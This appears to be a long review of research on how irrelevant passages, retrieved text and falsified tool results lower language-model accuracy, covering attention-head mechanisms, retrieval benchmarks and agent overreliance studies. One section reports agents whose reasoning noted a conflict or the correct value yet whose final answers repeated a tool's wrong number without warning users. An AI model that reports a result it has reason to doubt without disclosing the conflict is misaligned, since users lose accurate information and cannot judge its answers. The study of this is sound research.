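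Some attention heads then copy words from the prefix to the last position, where the model predicts the next word. When the experimenters replaced the information at one prefix word with that of another word, keeping the attention weights fixed, the heads' output shifted towards the new word. But stopping eight of these heads from reading the irrelevant prefix changed the right answer's logit by about 0.1 at most in any model, so their copying explains little of the loss.

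Other heads, in the middle layers, attend to words that fit the question, such as a city when the question asks for a capital. They put about 1% of their attention on the irrelevant text, but 19% to 27% on the right answer when the prefix stated it.

To find the heads associated with the damage, Kukreja and colleagues gave each head $h$ an intrusion score, averaged over $N$ examples:

$$s(h) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} a_i \max\left(0,\; D_i^{\text{alone}} - D_i^{\text{prefix}}\right)$$

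Here $a_i$ is the share of the head's attention from the last position to the prefix, and $D_i$ is the head's direct contribution to the right answer's logit, with the question alone or with the prefix added. If a head gives the prefix 20% of its attention on one example and its contribution falls from 0.5 to 0.2, that example adds 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06 to the sum. A head scores zero if it gives the prefix no attention or if its contribution doesn't fall. The heads with the highest scores are the *intrusion heads*.

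The score selects heads whose support for the right answer fell, so finding weaker support in them is partly built in. The source of the loss is more informative. A head's output is a sum over the words it reads, so the experimenters could separate the prefix's contribution from that of the rest of the input. The prefix's contribution promoted "Computers" and related words but had almost no average effect on the right answer. The loss came from the rest of the input. In GPT-2 XL, twenty intrusion heads' support for the right answer fell by 2.95, and the prefix's contribution accounted for only 0.04 of this. The sentence about computers makes the heads draw less support for "Berlin" from the rest of the input, rather than pushing "Berlin" down directly.

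The shift of attention is only part of the reason. The intrusion heads moved between 9% and 25% of their attention to a short prefix, but in Llama they took most of it from a marker at the start of the input rather than from the question's words. The largest fall in Llama's support came from what the heads read at the last position, which earlier layers had presumably altered.

The importance of these heads also varies between models. Resetting the top twenty heads to the outputs they would have had without a short irrelevant prefix reversed 93% of the drop in the right answer's logit in GPT-2 XL and 58% in Pythia, but only 24% in Llama and 18% in Mistral. In the two more recent models, Llama and Mistral, most of the drop therefore passes through other parts of the network.

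In Llama, none of the 36 heads known for entrainment was among the top 20 intrusion heads, so the two groups are not the same. But two unrelated groups of these sizes would share only 0.7 heads on average, so the lack of overlap doesn't show that intrusion and entrainment heads have opposite roles.

### Repairs and their cost to useful context

The broadest internal repair replaced the outputs of all attention heads in the middle third of the model, at the last position, with their outputs from a clean run on the question alone. This reversed 41% to 90% of the drop in the right answer's logit in every model except Qwen. It also removed much of the benefit of useful prefixes, such as "Germany's capital city is Berlin", because outputs from the clean run contain no information from the prefix. In Llama, a useful prefix raised the right answer's logit by 0.77, and the swap removed 68% of that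 gain.

Kukreja and colleagues then tested two other repairs on longer tasks. One replaced the model's entire internal state at the last position with the state from a clean run. The other used a mask to stop about ten intrusion heads, roughly 1% of all heads, from reading the context at that position. For example, adding irrelevant sentences to a set of arithmetic problems lowered Mistral's accuracy from 66% to 38%, and the mask raised it to 51%. The mask restored 13 of the 28 lost points, a recovery of 46%.

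| Task and added text | Clean state | Ten heads masked | Twenty heads masked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic with extra quantities | 96.7% | 57.3% | 28.8% |
| Arithmetic with one irrelevant sentence | 108.8% | 58.5% | 27.8% |
| Wikipedia questions with extra paragraphs | 85.5% | 48.5% | 29.5% |
| Medical questions with extra abstracts | 99.3% | 63.3% | 35.9% |
| Average | 97.6% | 56.9% | 30.5% |

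The 97.6% figure is less surprising than it looks because, in three of the four models, the experimenters replaced the state at layer 30 of 32, when the prediction is almost complete. The repair mostly copies in the clean run's answer. This shows that the damage is reversible at that point, but it isn't a practical fix, because anyone who could make the clean run could use its answer directly.

The mask can be applied without a clean run. When it stops a head from attending to the context, the head's attention spreads over the remaining words. If the context had received a share $a$ of the head's attention, the contribution of the other words grows by a factor of $1/(1-a)$. For example, their contribution grows by a third when $a = 0.25$.

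The experimenters protected useful context by leaving out heads that retrieve answers from it. With a helpful prefix, masking twenty heads chosen this way reduced the right answer's probability by only about 1% to 2% of its value, compared with 7% to 17% when they masked retrieval heads instead. The set in the table's last column included heads that also read useful context, and masking it recovered only about half as much accuracy.

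Several results weaken the case for the mask. The appendix gives an average recovery of 45.3% on the medical questions instead of 63.3%, which would lower the overall average to about 52%. The benefit also varied with the amount of added text. With eight extra Wikipedia paragraphs, Llama's accuracy fell from 68% to 18%, and the mask raised it to 47%. With four, accuracy fell to 44%, and the mask had no effect. When short factual prompts contained both a helpful and an irrelevant statement, masking the whole context made the right answer less likely in three of the five models. The mask can't identify the irrelevant part, so a user would need to know which part it was.

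The link between the mechanism and the repair is also weaker than the averages suggest. On simple factual prompts like the Germany example, a short irrelevant statement lowered the right answer's logit in Llama by 1.45, while masking ten heads raised it by only 0.009. The gains from masking on longer tasks must depend on something these prompts barely capture.

Nearly all the work on individual heads used open base models, which have learned to continue text but have not had chat training. These models had about 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, and the newest dates from 2024. A brief comparison included the chat-trained version of Llama-3.1-8B, and masking ten heads hardly changed the right answer's logit in either version. The experimenters tested larger models, with up to 72 billion parameters, only with the clean-state repair. Chat training may make the problem worse. *The Illusion of Robustness*,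 by Zhang and colleagues, reports that irrelevant text lowered the base version of Qwen3.5-9B's score on a general-knowledge exam by 13.7 points on its worst-affected tenth of questions, and the chat-trained version's by 21.3. For Gemma 4 12B, the losses were 24.5 and 40.7 points.

The results also don't apply to plausible false claims, which give the model a competing answer. In Kukreja and colleagues' earlier tests of model size, larger models resisted false claims better but copied random words more, so the two problems probably need different fixes.

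### When irrelevant text contains a usable number

An irrelevant sentence in an arithmetic problem often contains a number that the model could use. *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility* (Qu and Gomes, 2026) separated the effect of the number from that of the sentence around it. Llama-3.3-70B, working step by step, solved 95.0% of the original problems and 94.1% with an added clause without digits. It solved 89.8% when the clause mentioned a number in passing, and 78.0% when the same number appeared in a clause that seemed to call for a calculation.

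To locate the error, the researchers took a problem that the model solved with the harmless clause and failed with the tempting one. They copied the model's internal state for the question from the successful run into the failing run, one layer at a time. Copying it at any layer up to the 22nd of 80 fully restored the correct answer, but by layer 36 it had almost no effect. Their other tests indicated that the model chooses its arithmetic operations between these layers. The tempting clause therefore makes the model plan the wrong operations, before it inserts the numbers and calculates.

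Doubling the output of 134 heads that worked against using the clause corrected 51% of the failures. Doubling the output of about as many random heads from other layers corrected 19%, so some of the failures could be reversed by almost any disturbance.

### Whether reasoning removes the effect

Models that reason at length before answering have more opportunity to ignore irrelevant text. In tests from 2026, such text still made answers worse in many of these models, but how much worse depended heavily on the model and the text.

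In the Shakespeare experiment by Rodionov and colleagues, all five reasoning models tested lost accuracy on olympiad mathematics. The open model gpt-oss-120b fell from 73.8% to 64.0% on the mathematics and from 78.3% to 57.6% on graduate-level science questions. Kimi K2 Thinking lost about four points on each. In a closer look at two of the models, the harm occurred mainly on problems of medium and high difficulty.

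All five also reasoned for less time, and a further experiment suggests why. Rodionov and colleagues took nearly finished reasoning by Qwen3-32B, removed the last 64 tokens and had the model generate them again with different text at the start of the input. The model ended its reasoning in 21% of cases with no extra text and in 46% with 16,000 tokens of irrelevant text. With the irrelevant text, it also used words such as "wait" and "but" less than half as often. The reasoning up to that point was identical, so the irrelevant text itself made the model more likely to stop checking.

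A little reasoning protected GPT-5.4 from much of the harm done by meaningless words, but Zhang and colleagues found that raising reasoning effort from medium to high did not further reduce the losses on the worst-affected questions. At high effort, calculation errors almost disappeared, but the model still sometimes solved the wrong problem or applied the wrong rule. The made-up words shared almost nothing with the questions or answers, so copying alone is unlikely to explain the harm.

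Irrelevant text is harder for a model to ignore when it resembles part of the task. *QMFOL* (2026) added up to 20 distractor rules to logic problems. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 at high effort lost less accuracy than most of the other models. Qwen3-32B was the least robust, yet 600 tokens of plain filler hardly affected it. *Extraneous Cognitive Load in Large Language Models* (2026) found a similar difference across five models. In mathematics, moderately increasing the number of distractors did little harm, but making them more similar to the problem lowered accuracy. The loss was larger in analogy puzzles, where each distractor introduced another possible rule.

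Such distractors can also lengthen a model's reasoning. In *Lost in the Noise* (2026), reasoning models wrote more and became less accurate as the distractors became more similar to the question. Longer distractors did not lengthen the reasoning, which suggests that the models treated the similar text as useful information. Extra reasoning can therefore help a model recover from meaningless text, but it also gives the model more opportunity to reason from a misleading clue.

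## True passages that leave a model worse off than no passages

Retrieved text can make a model's answers less accurate even when it contains no false or misleading claims. In two experiments, one on laboratory safety and one on well-known facts, models were less accurate with true passages than with no passages, probably for different reasons.

### Laboratory questions with official safety guidance

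*LabSafety Bench* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2024) tests how well models handle safety questions from scientific laboratories. It has 765 multiple-choice questions, some with images, and 404 realistic scenarios. For each scenario, the model writes its own answers, identifying hazards and predicting the consequences of unsafe actions.

The researchers then added retrieval from authoritative sources, including the US workplace safety agency OSHA and the World Health Organization. For each question, they retrieved the two chunks of guidance closest to it in meaning, cut to 500 tokens. Most models, including strong commercial and open ones, were less accurate with the guidance than without it. *Contextual Distraction* (2026), a commentary on the study, calls the decline noticeable.

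Zhou and colleagues propose that even correct passages can draw a model away from small details in the question and override reasoning that would have led to a good answer. They call this contextual distraction. Suppose a student is heating a flammable solvent in a fume hood whose airflow alarm is flashing, and the search returns a page on solvents with sound advice about gloves, storage and fire extinguishers. The model might have pointed out the alarm without the page, but with it, the model might repeat the page's advice and leave out the most urgent hazard.

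This explanation is a hypothesis, because comparing scores can't show what a model attended to. It fits the work on intrusion heads, but those experiments used short factual prompts, which are very different from a laboratory scenario.

### Was the search too weak?

A rival explanation is that the search was poor. Two short chunks leave little room for an answer with several parts. A scenario mentions many objects and actions, so the chunk closest to the whole description may concern the wrong one. Some questions came from online searches rather than from the safety documents, so the collection probably lacked some of the answers. The paper also reports retrieval misses by ChemCrow, an agent that uses chemistry tools, so this search program is not the only one that has trouble finding the right safety information.

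A weak search explains why the passages didn't help, but not why the models did worse than they did with no passages. The useless passages must also have done harm, possibly by distracting the models. Weak search and distraction are therefore compatible explanations.

A separate test suggests that the search was not the only problem. Zhou and colleagues added hints to the questions without using a retriever, and strong models either gained nothing or did worse. However, a hint differs from a page of safety guidance and may only repeat information a strong model already has. A more direct test would give each model the most useful passage, chosen by an expert. If accuracy then rose above the no-context baseline, the search would be the main problem, but if accuracy still fell below it, the case for distraction would be much stronger.

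*Contextual Distraction* concludes from the study only that designers should not treat simple retrieval as a safety feature. It also notes that the journal received the paper in May 2025 and published it in January 2026, so the models tested were already old. In the later tests with whole documents, newer models usually lost only a few points, and their decline on laboratory questions may be smaller too.

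### When the instruction forbids the model to use what it knows

A model can also do worse with true passages because its instructions forbid it to use anything else. *In RAG We Trust?* shows this with a compressed version of Llama-3.1-8B and 49 questions (12 of them repeats), mostly about famous people and places. For each question, a search program chose three passages from about 19,600 sentences of evidence and ten fuller passages that the paper's author, Iliano Fasolino, had written to cover the facts in the questions.

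The system prompt told the model to answer "based ONLY on the provided context" and to say "Not enough information" if the context was insufficient. In the no-context baseline, the prompt told it to answer from its own knowledge. Each condition had 147 runs.

| Passages | Permitted source of the answer | Correct | Abstained | Remaining answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | The model's own knowledge | 83.7% | 0.0% | 16.3% |
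| Three retrieved | Only the passages | 77.6% | 12.2% | 10.2% |
| Three true but off-topic | Only the passages | 0.0% | 100.0% | 0.0% |

With off-topic passages, the model abstained every time, even though it could answer most of the questions from memory. The same thing happened on a smaller scale when the search failed to find the answer. Asked which team the American football player Colin Kaepernick played for, the model answered "San Francisco 49ers" without passages and "Not enough information" with them. The paper reports eight questions that the model answered correctly without retrieval but not with it, and the search had failed to find the answer to all eight.

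The six-point gap between the first two rows is weak evidence on its own. It amounts to nine runs, or three questions asked three times each. Eight questions were lost, so retrieval probably corrected several others. With only 37 different questions, a net difference this small could easily be due to chance. The different instructions may also have contributed, though the paper maintains that the direction of the result doesn't depend on the exact margin.

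The off-topic result is far too large to be chance, and here the instruction is the likely cause rather than a flaw in the comparison. But the experiment never tested off-topic passages with permission to use other knowledge, so it can't show how much harm the passages would do if the model were free to ignore them.

Simple arithmetic shows how demanding the rule is. Let $h$ be the share of questions for which the search finds the answer, and $r$ the share of those that the model then answers correctly. A model that strictly obeys the rule can score at most

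$$A_{\text{strict}} = hr$$

Suppose a model answers correctly only when the search finds the answer, and then with accuracy $r$. If the search finds the answer for a fraction $h$ of the questions, retrieval raises the score only when $hr > k$, where $k$ is the model's accuracy without retrieval. With $k$ = 84% and $r$ = 95%, the search has to find the answer for more than 88% of the questions. In the experiment by Ross and colleagues, the search found a gold page for only about 61%.

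If the model may fall back on its own knowledge, its accuracy becomes

$$A_{\text{free}} = hr + (1-h)m$$

where $m$ is its accuracy on the questions the search missed, with the useless passages still in view. Suppose $h$ = 80%, $r$ = 95% and $m$ = 60%. The strict rule gives 76%, which is worse than no retrieval, while the freer rule gives 88%. Distraction lowers $m$, but the strict rule sets the whole second term to zero.

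### Abstaining is different from answering wrongly

Both abstentions and wrong answers count as harmful flips if the model was right without the passages. But a model that abstains because the passages lack the answer has followed its instructions, which the designer can change. In contextual distraction, the model has the facts in its context but weighs them wrongly, so allowing it to use its own knowledge may not help.

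Someone who reads "Not enough information" knows to look elsewhere, while someone who reads an incomplete list of hazards may not notice the gap. If no abstention counted as correct, the answers in the table that were neither correct nor abstentions were wrong, and their number fell from 24 runs without passages to 15 with retrieved ones. The strict rule lost correct answers, but it also prevented some wrong ones. That tradeoff may be reasonable for a company whose chatbot must answer from current company policy, or for anyone asking about events after the model's training, where an answer from the model's own knowledge would often be a guess.

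A model won't always follow the rule so completely. Amiraz and colleagues gave a similar instruction, and Llama-3.1-8B still had a 31% chance of answering when it was given the misconception passage about *Smokey and the Bandit II*. Fasolino's off-topic passages were probably much easier to recognise as useless than a hard distractor like this one.

*In RAG We Trust?* also altered the retrieved passages by changing names or numbers or inserting a "not". When all three passages contained an alteration, 72.0% of the answers that had been correct with clean passages became incorrect. Most of this loss was probably due to caution, since the model abstained in 62.9% of these runs and the adoption rate for false claims was only 15.2%. But abstaining did not always mean that the model had rejected the false claim. Across the experiment, 57.6% of the answers that repeated an altered value also declined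 to commit, for example by quoting the false value and then calling the context insufficient. An evaluation that records these answers only as "abstained" would miss the repeated false values.

### Eleven models with ordinary search results

The largest test of ordinary retrieval had more favourable results. Cao, Radhakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Retrieval Robustness of Large Language Models*, objected that earlier work relied on artificial distractors. They took 1,500 questions from three standard sets and searched 20 million chunks of Wikipedia with two retrieval programs. Each of 11 models answered every question without retrieved text and with 5 to 100 retrieved chunks, which were arranged in three orders.

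Their main measure is the no-degradation rate, the share of cases in which the answer with retrieval is at least as good as the answer without it:

$$\text{NDR} = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{q,k,o} \mathbf{1}\left[f(q,k,o) \ge f(q,0)\right]$$

Here $f(q,k,o)$ is the score on question $q$ with $k$ chunks in order $o$, $f(q,0)$ is the score without retrieval, and $Z$ is the number of combinations. The bracket is 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Every model scored above 80% on this measure and on two others, which track whether adding or reordering chunks worsens an answer. GPT-4o and o3-mini exceeded 90%. For most models, average accuracy also rose with the number of chunks, presumably because a larger set is more likely to contain the answer.

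These are good results on realistic input, and they are strong evidence against the claim that retrieval usually makes models worse. But the no-degradation rate understates the risk to answers a model already gets right. If a model gets a question wrong without retrieval, its answer can't get worse, so the question always counts as a success. Mistral Large did worse with retrieval on about 14% of the questions. If a model answers 60% of all questions correctly alone, and retrieval turns correct answers wrong on 14% of all questions, the model loses 14/60, or about 23%, of its correct answers.

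This also explains why larger models sometimes had lower no-degradation rates than smaller ones. Llama-3.1-70B was less robust overall than the 8-billion-parameter version because it answered more questions correctly without retrieval, which left more correct answers for retrieval to spoil. Mistral Large beat o3-mini without retrieval, but with retrieval it scored below both o3-mini and its own baseline. That result is hard to reconcile with the claim in the paper's appendix that open models could always gain from retrieval, with a few exceptions that don't include Mistral Large. The claim may refer to the best number of chunks rather than to the average.

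Cao and colleagues estimated that Mistral Large and o3-mini could each gain 12 points if retrieval never made an answer worse. Showing models their own earlier answer made them more robust, but it could also lower the best score they reached with retrieval. Asking them to select the relevant chunks first did not improve robustness.

### Noise on top of retrieval

*URAG* (Nguyen, Dang and colleagues, 2026) compares eight retrieval methods on eight tasks, all converted to multiple choice. The table shows the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B without retrieval and with the simplest of these methods.

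| Task | No retrieval | Simple retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| Programming problems (ODEX) | 88% | 86% |
| Code from one large project (LCA) | 21% | 76% |
| Claims in conversations (DialFact) | 47% | 72% |
| Scientific claims (SciFact) | 45% | 70% |
| General questions (CRAG) | 55% | 68% |
| Health claims (HealthVer) | 45% | 54% |
| Olympiad problems (OlympiadBench) | 34% | 40% |
| News (NewsSum) | 36% | 37% |

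Retrieval helped on every task except ODEX, the one the model already did well. All eight methods scored below the baseline on ODEX. Seven lost two to five points, and the eighth, which used a weaker model, scored only 28%. Any one method's two-point loss may be chance, but the pattern is expected when a model has little to gain.

The experimenters then added ten random documents to the ten retrieved ones on three of the tasks. Accuracy on ODEX hardly changed, while most methods did much worse on LCA and DialFact. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that a model with strong knowledge of its own is less sensitive to irrelevant text. That is plausible, but this test compares noisy retrieval with ordinary retrieval rather than with no retrieval. On ODEX, ordinary retrieval had already made the model slightly less accurate, so the noise had no gain to remove. On LCA, the model depended almost entirely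 on the retrieved code, so anything that made the code harder to find could lead to many more wrong answers.

Cao and colleagues seem to report the opposite, that retrieval is more likely to harm models with more knowledge. The two findings are compatible because they concern different losses. Retrieval can spoil an answer only if the model would have been right without it, which is more often true of a strong model. Added noise can also remove the benefit of good evidence, and this hurts a weak model more because it depends more on that evidence.

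URAG also split the health questions by whether the model had answered them correctly without passages. RAPTOR searches a tree of summaries, and REPLUG reads each document separately and combines the predictions. Both kept more of the right answers than the other methods did, but corrected fewer of the wrong ones. A method that relies more on the model's own knowledge changes fewer answers in either direction.

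### What could reconcile the results

The instructions explain much of the contrast between Fasolino's results and those of Cao and colleagues. When the retrieved text lacked the answer, Cao's prompt instructed the model that it "must ignore the context" and answer from memory, with no option to decline. Fasolino's prompt required the model to decline instead of answering from memory. The same useless passage could therefore lead to an abstention in Fasolino's experiment and a correct answer in Cao's. In URAG, the model couldn't abstain even when the search found nothing, because it had to choose one of the listed options.

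Mistral Large did worse with the passages even though it was allowed to ignore them, so those errors can't come from obeying a strict rule to use them. Hard distractors or the length of the input are better explanations, but the experiment did not separate the two.

The kind of question probably matters as well. Cao and colleagues asked for short facts, which a single sentence can often supply. A question about a laboratory scenario may require the model to identify several hazards, some of them visible only in the details of the scenario, and a correct general rule can't replace those details. Retrieval did improve results on URAG's health and science tasks, which also used expert sources, but there the model had to judge whether the evidence supported a particular claim. That evidence was directly about the question, while a safety manual describes general practice that the model must apply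 to the scenario.

The retrievers differed too. Cao and colleagues supplied between 5 and 100 chunks, so a poor first result mattered less. The search covered only about three papers per question on HealthVer and one on SciFact, so it was unlikely to miss the relevant text entirely. The laboratory experiment supplied two chunks from a broad collection. Running its scenarios with more passages and explicit permission to ignore them would show how much of the decline depended on these choices.

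## Wrong results from search, sub-agents and code execution

A passage about the wrong thing can lead a model away from a right answer, but a web search, sub-agent or program can also return a wrong answer directly, often with nothing to mark it as an error. Agents have good reason to follow their tools, which are usually more reliable than a model's memory or mental arithmetic. But following a wrong result does harm when the agent could have answered the question correctly without the tool.

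### How the experimenters altered three tools

In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models with web search, a sub-agent and a code executor (a tool that runs a program and returns its output). For each tool, they took a correct result and changed only the part relevant to the answer.

The search test used 418 questions from FreshQA, a set of factual questions labelled by how quickly their answers change. Agents wrote their own queries and could search repeatedly. Another model rewrote the results to support a wrong answer, and the experimenters excluded any result that still contained the right one. In the plausible version, an agent asked who was chancellor of Germany might read that it was Olaf Scholz, a former chancellor. In the unrelated version, the results gave "11", the answer to a different question, and in the invented version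 they gave "Teslan Fengrave", who does not exist.

In the sub-agent test, agents had to summarise three documents. The sub-agent returned five sentences on each, without the source text. The test's 45 documents were well-known papers, nineteenth-century novels, and papers too new for any of the models to have seen in training. The plausible error replaced a main claim with a false one. For example, the summary of *Attention Is All You Need*, the paper that introduced the Transformer, described the Transformer as using convolution instead of attention. A milder version kept the true claims and added a false one.

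The code test had 300 calculations, such as the logarithm of 637.1 to base 2.5. The agent's program ran normally, but the experimenters then changed every number $o$ in its output to

$$o' = s \cdot o \cdot r^{d}, \qquad r = 1 + \frac{p}{100}$$

where $p$ sets the size of the error in per cent, $d$ is +1 or −1 and makes the number larger or smaller, and $s$ is +1 or −1 and keeps or reverses its sign. The true logarithm is 7.047. With $p$ = 20, the agent would see 8.456, 5.872 or the negative of one of these. For plausible errors, $p$ lay between 1 and 100, and about half the time it was below 10. For large errors it lay between 101 and 10,000.

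| Average of 14 models | Search | Sub-agent | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct without the tool | 54.7% | 28.8% | 85.3% |
| Adoption rate, plausible error | 68.0% | 40.1% | 35.5% |
| Override rate, plausible error | 56.4% | 26.8% | 33.5% |
| Adoption rate, other errors | 12.6% (unrelated), 36.9% (invented) | 27.3% (added claim) | 24.5% (large error) |

The override rate covers only items the model got right in at least two of three attempts without the tool. Even on those items, the models dropped the right answer for a plausible but wrong search result more than half the time. They adopted a real but wrong name far more often than an invented name, and an invented name more often than a stray number.

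The code average combines very different rates: models adopted the wrong number 56.3% of the time when it kept the right sign, but 14.7% of the time when the sign was reversed. Adoption also varied with the type of calculation. It was 13.0% for addition and 57.1% for logarithms, which are harder to estimate mentally.

A model that rarely adopts one tool's errors may often adopt another's. Muse-Glimmer-30B had an override rate of 4.7% with code but 59.1% with search. Gemini 3.7 Flash had among the lowest rates with both tools, at 7.1% with code and 21.3% with search. GPT-5.4-nano solved 93.6% of the calculations on its own, but adopted the wrong number on 60.2% of those it could solve.

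### Longer tasks and stronger models

Wrong results also changed answers in longer tasks. In one test, seven models answered multiple-choice questions about long texts after reading a sub-agent's report of eight to ten sentences. When one decisive sentence supported a wrong option, they chose that option 94.7% of the time, and the override rate was 91.9%. The override rate overstates the fault. The models could not see the text, so the report was their only evidence, whereas a model that can see a picture can check a caption against it. Some of the "overridden" answers were also probably lucky guesses, since the models scored 40.3% without a report, and guessing among four options would get at least two out of three answers right about 16% of the time.

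In another test, six models had to find a fact with one tool and use it in a calculation with another. They solved more than 98% of the problems when the tools returned correct results, but only between 19.8% and 26.2% when both returned errors.

Yang and colleagues tried four stronger models on 90 of the search questions, running each question once without search and once with plausible errors.

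| Model | Correct without search | Adoption rate | Override rate | 95% interval for the override rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 73.3% | 52.0% | 36.5% | 23.5–50.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 58.9% | 59.3% | 33.3% | 13.6–54.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 75.6% | 49.2% | 40.0% | 25.6–54.3% |
| Grok 4.6 | 70.0% | 48.9% | 34.9% | 23.8–46.8% |

These override rates are lower than the 14-model average of 56.4%, but the intervals are too wide to rank the four models. The comparison is also uneven because the rates exclude questions where the model never received the wrong answer. Grok received it on all 90 questions, and Sonnet 5 on only 60% of them. If Sonnet searched mainly when its confidence was low, its rate covers harder questions than Grok's.

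### The same number from a tool and from a user

The source of a wrong number made a large difference in the code test. Six models received the altered number as the result of their own tool call, as a statement from the user, or under a heading that labelled it as context.

| Adoption rate (override rate) | Search | Sub-agent | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool return | 75.4% (66.7%) | 39.0% (26.0%) | 40.2% (39.4%) |
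| User's message | 77.4% (71.1%) | 36.7% (25.6%) | 1.8% (0.2%) |
| Context heading | 82.7% (78.9%) | 37.4% (27.1%) | 3.8% (1.5%) |

The models almost always ignored a wrong number from a user and calculated the right one, but they adopted a wrong number from the code tool in two cases out of five. They were able to do the calculation, so the loss of accuracy came from not using that ability.

Search and sub-agents show no such gap, so models don't necessarily trust tools more than people. Yang and colleagues note that the three conditions also differed in tool access and in the structure of the exchange. Their code prompt told the model to "Use the tool to solve the problem", while the standard prompt without a tool told it to "Solve the problem yourself". The search prompt only mentioned that a tool was available. Part of the gap may therefore come from the model following instructions,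 as with the earlier model that abstained because its prompt forbade it to use its own knowledge.

The agent had also written the program, and the program was correct, so it had reason to expect a correct output. It has no such reason to trust a number that a user gives without any working. A test with the code tool available but no instruction to use it would help separate these explanations.

### Noticing the conflict without correcting the answer

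Many agents behaved as if something was wrong. Nearly every model called the code tool more often when it returned false results than when it returned true ones. Yet only 4.2% of the final answers that adopted an error from search or code warned the user about it. Muse gave most of those warnings, and it warned the user in 53.3% of the search answers where it adopted an error. Excluding Muse, the overall warning rate was 1.5%.

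Yang and colleagues had the full reasoning text from two Qwen models and used another model to search it for signs of doubt. Qwen3-30B-Think adopted a wrong number from the code tool in 355 runs. Its reasoning mentioned a conflict in 312 of these and the correct value in 259, but none of the 355 final answers warned the user. The larger Qwen3-235B-Think mentioned a conflict in 96.0% of such runs and the correct value in 64.2%, and warned the user in 6.9%.

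These figures count remarks about rounding or formatting as conflicts, and a model could write the correct value while still doubting it, so they do not show that the models knew the right answer and hid it. In the search test, the same two models mentioned the correct answer in only 17.6% and 28.5% of the runs where they adopted the wrong one. The GPT and Gemini models provide only summaries of their reasoning, and often not even those, so their lower figures are hard to compare. But the Qwen code results rule out simple inattention as the whole explanation, because in most of those runs the model wrote down the right number and then reported the tool's number instead.

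Turning on reasoning still reduced how often the larger Qwen model adopted plausible errors, from 75.7% to 57.7% with search and from 37.9% to 19.2% with code.

### Prompts, labels, training and steering

Yang and colleagues tested three added instructions on six models. *Compare* told the agent to weigh the returned result against its own knowledge and the limits of the task. *Verify* told it to run a different kind of check if it found a conflict. *Disclose* told it to state any unresolved conflict in its answer. Each cell in the table shows accuracy when the returned results were correct, followed by how often the model adopted plausible errors.

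| Tool | No instruction | Compare | Verify | Disclose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 94.2% / 75.4% | 90.9% / 67.6% | 94.2% / 70.0% | 93.3% / 72.0% |
| Sub-agent | 68.1% / 39.0% | 63.7% / 29.3% | 69.9% / 35.2% | 66.4% / 38.0% |
| Code | 99.8% / 40.2% | 100.0% / 31.2% | 99.9% / 30.4% | 99.9% / 38.6% |

Yang and colleagues prefer *Verify* because *Compare* also made agents doubt good search results and summaries. With correct search results, though, the drop in accuracy under *Compare* came from one model, Qwen3-30B, which fell from 90.7% to 71.5%. The other five models averaged 94.9% without the instruction and 94.8% with it. Qwen also received the altered answer much less often, probably because it searched less. With sub-agents, the drop in accuracy was more widespread.

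The effect of *Verify* also varied between models, which the averages don't show. With the code tool, it lowered GPT-5.4-nano's adoption rate by 29.1 points but didn't change Gemma-4-31B's. On search questions where the error reached a model both with and without the instruction, *Verify* lowered adoption by an average of 4.0 points, less than the table suggests.

The experiment's design also limited how much *Verify* could help. A second search returned rewritten results too, and the code tool multiplied every number by the same factor each time. An agent that repeated the calculation, or solved the problem by another method in code, would therefore get the same wrong answer. It could have exposed the fault by using the tool to compute 2 + 2. The same instruction might help more with a real tool that fails only occasionally.

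Labels on the search results had a small effect. When every result was labeled "low" reliability and the prompt told the model to consider the label, average adoption was 70.3%, compared with 74.9% for "high" and 75.4% without labels. Adoption was nearly the same whether the label named Reuters (72.2%) or Reddit (72.0%). When the prompt didn't tell the model to consider the labels, none of them had a clear effect. All the results in a set had the same label, so a model that discounted one result had no better-labeled result to use instead.

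Fine-tuning three open models on search examples in four ways had mixed effects. The most successful method, direct preference optimisation, trained each model to prefer whichever of two responses resisted a false search result. Adoption fell in all three models, but the largest drop was only 4.7 points, and the model with that drop also lost 1.7 points of accuracy when search results were correct. Training GPT-OSS-20B to imitate successful runs with correct search results raised its adoption rate by 12.1 points and cut its accuracy by 11.0. Rewarding correct answers largely preserved accuracy but lowered adoption in only one model. The training sets held only a few hundred examples or questions, so larger ones might work better.

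The last remedy acted on the model's internal activity. From that activity, a simple classifier could distinguish accepted true returns from accepted false ones almost perfectly in three models, scoring between 0.993 and 1.000, where 0.5 is guessing. The models therefore contained information associated with the error even when their answers did not reflect it.

Yang and colleagues measured the average difference in a model's internal activity between false and true returns, then steered the model by adding a multiple of that difference as it wrote. Adding a quarter of the difference lowered Qwen3-30B's adoption rate from 58% to 45% and raised its accuracy with false returns from 23% to 29%. Adding the full difference lowered adoption to 3%, but it also lowered accuracy with correct returns from 100% to 10%. In Gemma-4-31B, steering in the intended direction lowered accuracy with false returns,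 while moderate steering in the opposite direction raised it from 17% to 36%. Steering with this difference is evidently not a reliable way to correct for false returns.

### False leads compared with no evidence

None of these tests shows whether an agent would do better with no evidence. Zhang and colleagues made that comparison in *Don't Blindly Trust It*, using their matched baseline without evidence. Their main test allowed the agent up to eight steps per HotpotQA question. They scored answers with F1, which measures how closely an answer's words match the reference answer, with a maximum of 100.

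| Model and task | Faithful evidence | No evidence | Misleading evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, HotpotQA (F1) | 65.8 | 52.7 | 2.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, HotpotQA (F1) | 44.8 | 22.3 | 4.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, HotpotQA (F1) | 39.1 | 2.9 | 0.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, fact checking (accuracy) | 84.2% | 67.1% | 11.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, arithmetic with a calculator (accuracy) | 83.0% | 52.0% | 14.0% |

Good evidence raised GPT-4o's score by 13 points over its score without evidence, while misleading evidence lowered it by 50. A designer who measured only the gain would miss the larger risk.

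The "misleading" results here differ from the false claims in the tests by Yang and colleagues. On HotpotQA, the agent asked for one page and received true paragraphs from another. GPT-4o took an average of 7.81 steps out of a possible eight, so it probably kept searching for the page it had requested, often until it ran out of steps, rather than believing a wrong answer. The arithmetic test is closer to a false claim because the calculator returned numbers about 10% off, but it was a pilot with 100 problems.

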